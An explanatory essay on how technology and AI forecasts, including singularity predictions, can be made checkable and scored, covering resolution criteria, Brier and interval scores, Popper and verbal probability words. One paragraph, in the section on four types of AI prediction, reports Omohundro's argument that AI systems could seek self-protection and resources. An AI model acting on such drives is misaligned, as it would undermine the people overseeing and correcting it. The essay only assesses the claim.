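# Qualitative and quantitative technology forecasts, and whether predictions of a "singularity" can be evaluated

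## What a forecast must state before it can be checked

A technology forecast is a claim about what people will be able to build or do at some later time, or about what will happen as a result. A forecast is quantitative if it contains at least one number for the outcome, the date or the probability, and qualitative if it contains none. Either kind can be vague, meaning that reasonable judges who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

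Predictions of a technological singularity are among the most ambitious technology forecasts. The singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological change, usually through machine intelligence, goes beyond what people can predict or control. Authors define it differently, and many connect it with an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which machines design better machines, each faster than the last. Evaluating these predictions would require telling whether a singularity has happened once the predicted date arrives, and judging before then whether the people who predict one are credible.

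### The parts of a checkable forecast

For a stranger to be able to check a forecast, it must state an event, a date or period, a probability, a source of facts and a judge. Forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for the written rules on how to decide whether the forecast came true and who decides.

The event is usually the hardest part of a forecast to state precisely. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 82 experts about the next fifty years (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). Each panel of experts answered four rounds of questionnaires and saw a summary of its earlier answers between rounds. One item concerned drugs that control personality. At first the median expert gave such drugs an even chance of being in use by 2050. The experimenters suspected that the experts were interpreting the question differently,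 so they narrowed it to widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median moved to 2000. They then excluded alcohol and circulated the dissenters' reasons, and the median moved to 1983. Because the panel was small and its membership changed between rounds, Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the spread of answers, and they were less sure that it had moved the median.

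A forecast must state whether it means "in 1990" or "by 1990", which are different claims. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes a 1978 prediction that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems close. But the analysts Open Philanthropy commissioned read every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Employment had already reached 55% in 1985, so they marked the forecast incorrect for being too late.

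Careful resolution criteria also name the data source that will be used to check the forecast, and a fallback. A forecaster in 1967 expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Although this is a basic statistic, the same analysts found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Even an excellent record can be interrupted. According to NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, its carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii were suspended in November 2022 when the volcano erupted. NOAA also occasionally revises its figures for earlier years.

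A forecast of an event that is hard to define can still be checked if it names a judge. Open Philanthropy describes a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, about whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction gave off substantial excess heat. "Fairly convincing" is a matter of opinion, so the question page named two people to settle it, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. The drawback is that forecasters must predict not only the physics but also the judges' behavior, including the chance that a judge will refuse to rule.

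Some forecasts are also conditional. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. This forecast can be checked only if somebody builds such an AI, so it must define "human-level" as exactly as "mass unemployment".

### Words can be exact and numbers can be vague

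Meteorologists, who check more forecasts than anyone, also check forecasts made in words. The World Meteorological Organization's forecast-verification group lists worded outlooks as a separate type of forecast, with methods for checking them. These methods sort both the outlook and the weather into yes and no, or into several categories, and compare the two.

Armstrong and colleagues quote a remark that they credit to a Boeing engineer about the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." The prediction is clear, even though it gives no number for the outcome, no date and no probability, and it turned out to be wrong.

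A forecast in Open Philanthropy's collection held that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It counts as quantitative under the definitions above because it gives a year, but it describes fusion's contribution only in words. Gordon and Helmer, in their sketch of the world of 2000, expected controlled thermonuclear power to be a source of new energy. The first forecast is easy to mark as right and the second as wrong, because fusion supplied no commercial energy in 2000. Nobody had defined "significant", but zero is insignificant under any definition. If fusion had supplied 1% of the world's electricity, judges could well have disagreed about the first forecast. Whether a vague word makes a forecast hard to judge therefore depends partly on the outcome, which the forecaster cannot know in advance.

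A forecast can give an exact date and still be too vague to check. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the original paper to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. The RAND study contains a loose and a precise version of nearly the same idea. Its sketch of the year 2000 includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Open Philanthropy reasonably asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would qualify. The panel's own item was much more precise. It described a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, where "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. A machine that can do nothing else would qualify under that wording. Readers could still disagree about which test to use,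 but they would have far less to argue about.

### Carbon dioxide and the weather

Whether a forecast can be checked depends heavily on the event it names. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. According to yearly averages from the American government's record, reprinted by the investment website Net Zero Investor, the concentration was 368.97 ppm in 2000, 378.97 in 2005 and 381.13 in 2006. The forecast was too high by about 11 ppm, or 3%, and the concentration passed 380 ppm about six years later than predicted.

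Knowing how far each forecast missed lets a judge compare them. Common Dreams (2014), a news site, quotes the meteorologist J. S. Sawyer, who reported two other estimates for 2000 made at around the same time: 400 ppm from a scientist named Bolin and 375 ppm from a conference. All three forecasts were too high. The conference missed by about 6 ppm and Bolin by about 31. Because there is no dispute over what carbon dioxide is, a judge can rank the forecasts by their errors.

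Open Philanthropy gives the 1964 forecast about weather forecasting as "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." In Gordon and Helmer's report, each expert assigned probabilities to a series of periods, and the experimenters calculated the year by which each expert thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. The median of these years was 1975, with a quarter of the experts below 1972 and a quarter above 1988. The range in Open Philanthropy's version therefore shows the spread of the experts' opinions, not a period in which they all expected the event.

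This forecast gives a date and a probability, but nobody can check it, whereas the carbon dioxide forecast can be checked even though it gives no probability. This forecast doesn't say how accurate "reliable" is, how many days ahead it applies, or whether it refers to temperature or rain. A judge who wanted tomorrow's temperature to within a few degrees might think that reliable forecasts existed before the panel met, while one who wanted the hour of a shower ten days ahead might think that they still don't exist.

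### Rewriting a vague sentence

Operationalising a vague claim means replacing it with one that has resolution criteria. The invented forecast "AI will soon take over office work" has none, so no set of facts would force its author to admit a mistake. It needs four additions before it can be checked.

1. *The event.* "The number of customer service representatives employed in the United States will fall below half its level of May 2025." Two readers can now look at the same employment figures and agree on whether this has happened yet. The author is still safe, because it could always happen later.
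2. *The date.* "The number will be below half that level in May 2030." Now the forecast can fail, which is roughly what philosophers mean by calling a claim falsifiable.
3. *The source and the judge.* "The yearly occupational survey of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will settle the matter. If the Bureau has dropped or redefined the occupation, a labour economist named today will decide." Strangers can now check the result without asking the author what the sentence was supposed to mean.
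4. *The probability.* "The chance of this is 15%." Now a judge can score the forecaster's confidence, and compare it with that of somebody who said 60%.

The last version is a proxy question, a checkable question that stands in for a vaguer one that people care about. The two can have different answers. Companies could halve their American call centres by moving the jobs abroad, and the forecast would come true even if AI played no part. They could also hand most of the work to AI and keep the staff for other tasks, and the forecast would fail. Several proxy questions would cover the original idea better than one, but still not completely.

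Armstrong and colleagues do the same with claims that are much further from anything measurable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that refers indirectly to itself and that a consistent formal system cannot prove. His argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, so no test of performance could count against it. Armstrong and colleagues take the intuition behind it and extract a weaker claim that experience can test, namely that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They add that the original author may reject the extracted version, and that critics are tempted to exaggerate an opponent's claim while supporters are tempted to weaken their own. It is sensible to test the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, and to choose that version before anyone looks at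 the answer.

### Scoring probabilities

Checking a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, because they allowed a 20% chance that it wouldn't. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on.

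The standard measure for a set of probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier wanted a way of marking forecasters that would not tempt them to "play the system". In its common form the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as bad. Ten such forecasts, of which eight come true, average 0.16.

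Because the score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the believed chance is $p$ and the stated one is $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest when $q = p$.

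Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those above. His worked example uses ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained three times. Converted to the common form, they scored about 0.095. A forecaster who knew only the overall frequency of rain and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. A score means little unless one knows what an unskilled forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

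Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated. Rain came more often when forecasters gave it a higher chance, but when they put the chance at 80% or more, it came no more than half the time. They were badly overconfident at that end of the scale, and could use such a table to adjust their forecasts. But good calibration alone is a modest achievement, since, as Open Philanthropy points out, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Brier's score also rewards forecasts close to 0 or 100%, provided that they are right.

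A measure of this kind could have repaired the weather item of 1964, fourteen years after Brier published his. The panel might have defined "reliable" as next-day rain forecasts that beat the local frequency of rain by a fixed margin over a year. (A fixed score would not do, since in a desert anyone can score well by forecasting no rain.)

A forecaster who gives no probabilities cannot be scored this way, because the formula requires a value for $p_i$. Suppose that half of someone's predictions came true. If the forecaster had held each of them with 90% confidence, the Brier score would be 0.41, which is far worse than guessing. At 50% confidence, it would be 0.25 and the calibration would be perfect. If a judge took every "will" as a claim of certainty, it would be 0.50. The predictions and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so the score would depend entirely on how much confidence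 the judge assumed the forecaster had. A judge can still count how many predictions came true, but this rewards people for predicting easy things.

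## When a prediction can be proved wrong, and how precision is scored

Adding a date to the invented forecast about office work meant that it could fail. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Popper wanted to separate scientific theories from other claims, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts.

### "Some day", "never" and "by 2040"

Consider three forecasts about fusion power:

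- Some day a fusion plant will sell electricity.
- No fusion plant will ever sell electricity.
- A fusion plant will sell electricity by the end of 2040.

One working plant would prove a "some day" prediction right, but nothing could prove it wrong, because the plant could always come later. Popper calls such claims existential. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

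A prediction that something will never happen is the reverse. A single plant would refute the claim that none will ever be built, but no amount of waiting would prove it. The Boeing engineer's remark that there would never be a bigger plane had this form. According to Popper, the laws of nature also have this form. For example, the law of conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine.

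The forecast for 2040 can be proved right or wrong because its date limits the search. Nobody can search the whole world for all time to show that something doesn't exist, but people can often search a limited area over a limited period. The search must also be practical. A plant that sells electricity would be hard to miss because it has customers. A forecast that some government will secretly build a certain weapon by 2040 also has a date, but an outsider who finds no such weapon in 2041 hasn't proved the forecast wrong.

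A claim that looks like a general law can also be impossible to refute because it sets no deadline. One example is "Whenever a raw material runs short, inventors find a substitute." A shortage without a substitute doesn't count against this claim, because inventors may still find one. Popper makes the same point about a coin. No finite series of tosses can refute "after every head there will be a tail", because the tail may come at any later time, whereas "after every head the next toss is a tail" would be refuted almost at once. Adding "within twenty years" to the claim about shortages would make it possible to refute with historical evidence.

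To prove a prediction wrong, people must still agree on what happened. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict. A jury follows a procedure, and a critic can challenge its verdict by showing that it broke the rules. Written resolution criteria and a named judge give a forecast the same kind of procedure.

### How much a forecast rules out

Popper also used falsifiability to compare claims. He called the observations that would contradict a claim its potential falsifiers. If $F(A)$ is the set of potential falsifiers of claim A, then A is more falsifiable than B when

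$$F(B) \subsetneq F(A)$$

In words, everything that would contradict B would also contradict A, and some further observations would contradict only A.

"A fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040" is more falsifiable than the same forecast for 2050. If no plant has sold electricity by the end of 2050, both forecasts are wrong, but if the first plant starts selling it in 2045, only the 2040 forecast is wrong. A forecast that the first sale will happen between 2038 and 2040 rules out even more. The more possible futures a forecast rules out, the more informative it is, and the less likely it is to be true. A forecaster who cares only about being right can therefore improve the odds by claiming less. Popper thought that scientists should instead look for theories that rule out as much as possible.

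This comparison works only when one set of potential falsifiers contains the other. Neither set contains the other for a forecast of fusion power by 2040 and a forecast of a malaria cure by 2040, so Popper would call them non-comparable. He thought that putting all claims on a single scale would require an arbitrary choice about how to measure them. A judge can't determine by logic alone whether a forecast about energy is bolder than one about medicine.

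### Testing probabilities

A forecast of an 80% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040 rules out neither outcome. Popper accepted that no number of observations can contradict a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, though the chance is only about one in a million, so twenty heads don't contradict the claim that the coin is fair.

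Popper admitted that this seemed a fatal objection to his theory, since physicists routinely test probabilities with success. He answered that scientists decide to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, which he called "practical falsification". This requires a convention about how improbable a result must be to count against the hypothesis, which scientists should set before they see the results.

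The same approach works for forecasters. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, and only eight happen. If the probabilities were right, eight or fewer would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. No single miss refutes the forecaster, but a judge can reasonably reject the forecasts as a set. This calculation depends on the events being unrelated. Twenty forecasts about AI that all assume cheaper computer chips could fail together for that one reason, and the twenty misses would then be much weaker evidence than they appear.

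### Judging a vague forecast by all its readings

Open Philanthropy describes a sensible way to judge a forecast whose wording is unclear. The judge counts the forecast as true if it came true on every reasonable reading and false if it failed on every one, and can't decide if it came true on some readings but not others. For example, the forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 is true by this rule.

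A 1964 forecast about computers is much harder to judge. The forecast was that "a central data storage facility with wide access", for retrieving general or specialised information, would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy asks whether "wide access" means access by thousands, millions or billions of people.

If it means thousands, the forecast came true, because researchers and lawyers were already searching distant databases over telephone lines in the 1970s. If it means billions, the forecast failed, because the internet didn't reach its first billion users until the 2000s. If it means millions, the answer depends on what "central" means. By the end of the 1980s, several million French homes and offices had terminals for Minitel, a national network where people could look up telephone numbers, train times and much else. A judge who counts a network as a facility could mark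 the forecast as true, while one who expects a single store of data in one place could mark it as false, since Minitel connected its users to many separate services. The forecast is undecidable because the two judges could agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts.

The forecast is still falsifiable. If nobody had connected a computer to a telephone line by 1991, it would have been false on every reading. A vague forecast rules out only what every reasonable reading of it rules out, which is usually much less than any single reading rules out. In Popper's terms, the vague version has less content than each of the precise versions. In his lecture *Science*, Popper accused soothsayers of exploiting this by making predictions so vague that they could hardly fail.

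Vague wording also lets the author choose an interpretation after the outcome is known. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a 1965 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, but he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities. He later maintained that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this and judge him by what he wrote in 1965. Predictions should be judged this way whether a later reinterpretation is friendly or hostile.

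### Scoring wide and narrow ranges

A forecaster can also avoid being wrong by giving exact earliest and latest dates that are very far apart, but people who ask for an estimate usually want a narrower range. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They tested it in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference.

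*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one comparison in which participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the correct answer was 159. 90% of them preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contains 159.

To explain such preferences, Yaniv and Foster divide the distance between the truth and the middle of a range by the width of the range. An estimate of 120–140 gets about 1.5, and 130–132 gets 14. The two are almost equally far from 159, but the person who said 130–132 claimed far more precision. In the comparison that participants saw, the middle of 140–150 is slightly closer to the truth than the middle of 50–300 (14 away instead of 16). Some people may have preferred 140–150 for that reason, though a difference of two countries seems unlikely to explain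 a majority of 90%.

The trade-off may help explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. In the 1997 paper, 43 people gave ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and were supposed to be 95% confident in each range. The ranges contained the true value only 43% of the time. The typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another group chose the precision they would be comfortable with in a casual conversation with a friend, and their ranges were about as wide as the first group's. Asking for 95% confidence therefore seems to have made little difference.

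Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people may make narrow guesses because they want to be informative, and that psychologists have been too quick to blame overconfidence. This seems plausible, but it doesn't help a reader who trusts a "95%" range and finds the truth outside it more than half the time. Yaniv and Foster note that people reward an informative estimate immediately, while the reward for accuracy comes later, which for a forecast about 2050 may be after the forecaster has retired.

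The interval score is a way of charging forecasters for both width and error. Suppose that a forecaster gives a range from $l$ to $u$ and says that the answer will fall inside it with probability $1-\alpha$. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The score is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{miss}$$

where the miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the value is inside. Lower is better. With an 80% range, $2/\alpha$ is 10, so each year of width costs 1 point and each year of error costs 10. If the event happens in 2026, three forecasters would score as follows.

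| 80% range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2030–2032 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 |
| 2000–2100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The century-long range is the safest, but it scores worse than even a range that missed the event by four years. It gets the worst score because a range that wide gives almost no information about when to expect the event.

The factor $2/\alpha$ gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. Moving the end of an 80% range one year later always adds 1 penalty point, and it removes 10 if the event happens after the new end. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a later date is above 10%. The same is true at the start of the range, so the best 80% range leaves a 10% chance beyond each end.

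The ranking in the table depends on the confidence level. If the same three ranges had been given with 98% confidence, each year of error would have added 100 points, and 2030–2032 would have scored 402, far worse than the century-long range. The same is true of the United Nations estimates. As 80% ranges, 140–150 scores 100 and 50–300 scores 250, so the range most participants preferred has the better score. As 98% ranges, they score 910 and 250, and the majority's preference seems wrong. Yaniv and Foster's example gave no confidence level, so participants had to assume one or ignore it.

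Technology forecasts are also difficult to score because the event may never happen. There is then no true date to put in the formula, and a judge can only say that the score of every expired range is still getting worse. Somebody who thinks fusion power might never arrive should state that probability separately, and give a date range that assumes it does arrive.

### Blaming another assumption

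A failed forecast doesn't show which of the forecaster's beliefs was wrong. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine pointed out that scientists derive predictions from a theory together with other assumptions, such as that their instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If a theory $T$ and other assumptions $A$ together imply a false prediction, it follows only that $T$ or $A$ is false.

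Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some supposed there was another unknown planet, but there wasn't one, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, concluded that scientists may protect a central theory by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called a research programme degenerating if the changes only explained away past failures. Popper similarly required a theory to be definite enough for everyone to recognise a new assumption as a revision.

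AI forecasts are easy to revise in this way. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who believes that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of ability, and who works out the date from Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years. If the date passes without AI, the expert can keep Moore's law and raise the level required. That revision may be correct, but the original forecast is still false, and a judge can mark it as false without judging the theory. It is then useful to ask whether the revised theory predicts anything new in the next few years, or only a later date for the same event.

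### Evidence that falls short of refutation

Popper's test leaves out evidence that makes a claim less likely without refuting it. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, handle this with Bayes' rule. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a fusion plant will ever sell electricity, and that if it happens, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next 100 years. After 50 years without a plant, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability from 50% to 33%. Those 50 years don't refute the prediction that a plant will sell electricity some day, but they give its supporter good reason to be less confident.

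However, this calculation depended on when the person expected the plant, which the words "some day" don't specify. If they had spread the possible dates evenly over the next 10,000 years, 50 years without a plant would have lowered the probability only to 49.9%. If they had said nothing about when to expect it, $P(E \mid H)$ would have no value, and the 50 years couldn't count for or against the claim. So the Bayesian reply only weakens Popper's requirement. Forecasters no longer have to name an observation that would prove the claim wrong, but they still have to say which observations are more likely if it is right.

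### Prophecy and the growth of knowledge

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future of a whole society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked "historicism", by which he meant the view that social scientists should discover the laws of history and use them to predict what will happen. His best-known target was Marxism.

Popper argued that scientists test a law on new instances, but there has been only one human history. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, he compares this to watching a single caterpillar. Observing it carefully won't help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly if they have never seen other caterpillars. Historians can find trends, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper therefore accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold, but objected to unconditional prophecies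 about history.

Some defenders of Marx reply that he described tendencies rather than inevitable outcomes. A writer for the economics site Mises Wire accepts that if they are right, Popper was wrong to call Marxism historicist. People who predict a singularity could make the same reply, but then they would have to state the conditions their prediction depends on, such as continued growth in computing power, and say what they expect if those conditions fail.

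Popper later thought that he had found something stronger. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his preface of 1957, in which he says that he had previously shown only that historicism was "a poor method" and had now refuted it. Another blogger, ayjay, reprints the argument, which begins with three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
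2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concludes that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics. In support of step 2, he argues that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. To predict quantum mechanics in full in 1900, someone would have had to invent it. If the argument works, it is a serious problem for technology forecasts, because new technology depends so directly on new knowledge. But Popper allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge will affect the outcome.

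Step 2 is the weakest part, and Mises Wire questions it too. Predicting that somebody will make a discovery doesn't require knowing what the discovery will be. A forecaster can predict that chemists will find a battery material with twice today's capacity by 2035 without knowing what it is made of, and the forecast can still be right or wrong. People can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery. Popper himself mentions hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, which nobody found until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory to deduce several of its properties. Popper could answer that Bohr's theory already contained the knowledge and only confirmation remained. That is fair, but a lot of technology is similar, in that the principle is already established and only the engineering remains to be done.

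Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind covers problems that people can confidently expect to solve with enough work and money. Their main example is Moore's law, since the efforts of many engineers have averaged out to fairly steady growth. Insight covers problems that need a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture. They ask how anyone would forecast the date of that proof. Popper's argument is much more convincing for insight than for grind, so how strongly it counts against a dated forecast of human-level AI depends on which of the two AI mostly requires. Armstrong and colleagues think few forecasters have made a good case that grind is enough. One exception is the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

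### Four types of AI prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types that overlap somewhat. They offer one set of tools to assess all four, but in practice the types need different tests.

| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | Check on the date |
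| Scenarios | If somebody builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | Check if the condition comes true, and examine the reasoning until then |
| Plans | People can build an AI by scanning a brain and simulating it | Try the plan, or check the steps along the way |
| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology | Expose the hidden assumptions and extract something that experience can test |

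(In the Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine.) Timelines are usually unconditional, while scenarios and plans are conditional predictions, the kind Popper accepted.

Under the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, ten researchers would spend two months working on how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. The organisers included several of the most qualified people in the world. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, but judge its predictions very wrong because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers expected. That verdict seems fair if applied to what the organisers hoped for, but their written prediction was "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems, and a generous judge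 could find a reading on which that came true.

Issues and metastatements are the hardest to test, since many of them come from philosophical arguments. In the well-known Chinese room argument, for example, John Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering messages in Chinese, a language he didn't understand. He argued that a computer could likewise behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. As with Lucas's argument about Gödel sentences, no performance by a machine could prove him wrong, so Armstrong and colleagues again extracted a prediction from the intuition behind the argument. The prediction is that if two otherwise equal teams try to build a machine that passes the Turing test, the team that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than the one that uses standard programming. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Today's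 AI systems use artificial neural networks, which were loosely inspired by brain cells but run on ordinary chips, so either side could cite them as support.

Sometimes it helps to split a claim into a weak version and a strong one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if nobody had programmed them to. One of his examples was a superintelligent chess computer that seeks power because power would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues separate the claim that a typical AI design *could* develop such drives from the claim that it very likely *would*, and find that Omohundro gives strong evidence for "could". In Popper's terms, "could" is close to an existential claim, so one good example is enough to establish it and no number of harmless machines can refute it. "Very likely would" is a claim about frequency,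 so people would have to test it on many different designs.

Forecasts that extend a trend into the distant future are hard to test for a different reason: nobody wants to wait for the date. Armstrong and colleagues propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They apply this check to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. Industry could plausibly have started much later if Europe had had little coal, so the pattern may depend heavily on luck. Moore's law does better on this check, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilisation continued. Nobody can observe these alternative histories, so the check can't refute a model, and they present it mainly as a way of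 finding out where people disagree.

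## Experiments on forecasts in words and in numbers

Most forecasters who say how confident they are use words such as "likely" or "a fair chance". A judge could calculate a Brier score for these forecasts if everybody agreed on the probability each word stood for. But the evidence shows that people often disagree, sometimes even when they wrote the forecast together.

### "Serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

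In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

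Kent and a colleague responded by drawing up a table of five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". The table had no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table put at 30%, but told readers that it meant about one chance in four. Some colleagues liked the table and others laughed at it, and he gave up trying to have it printed in every estimate.

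A better-known misunderstanding came before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how President Kennedy asked his most senior military officers to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their report described this only as "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable. The story shows how a reader can take a forecast in words to mean roughly the opposite of what was intended. However, it depends partly on what people remembered after the invasion had failed, and Kennedy might have approved the plan even if he had been told the 30% figure.

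### How widely readers differ

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average meanings that people, mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers, gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly between studies, so they thought a standard list of meanings might work. The exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. They also found that adding a word like "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70% on average, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

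Part of their evidence came from a new survey of science writers. According to the survey's archived data, 238 of the 637 people they approached (37%) replied. Science writers probably think about these words more than most readers do.

Similar averages don't show that individuals agree. If half of each group thinks a word means 50% and the other half thinks it means 90%, every group will average 70%. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite an earlier study in which individual readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. So when a forecaster calls something likely, one reader could expect it to happen while another expects it not to.

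Adam Kucharski's online quiz collected a much larger set of answers. Over 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases and compared the phrases in pairs, according to TidyTuesday's *How likely is ‘likely’?* (2026). Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in British government use. People split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but the result fits the older evidence, in which "possible" and phrases built on it also caused the most difficulty for Kent's board and for Mosteller and Youtz.

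Publishing official definitions doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines its probability words. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people understood them, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence described heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely" to become more frequent, which the IPCC defines as a chance of over 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%.

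The Brier score shows how much such a misunderstanding can cost. If an event has a true chance $p$ and a reader believes $q$, the reader's expected score simplifies to

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

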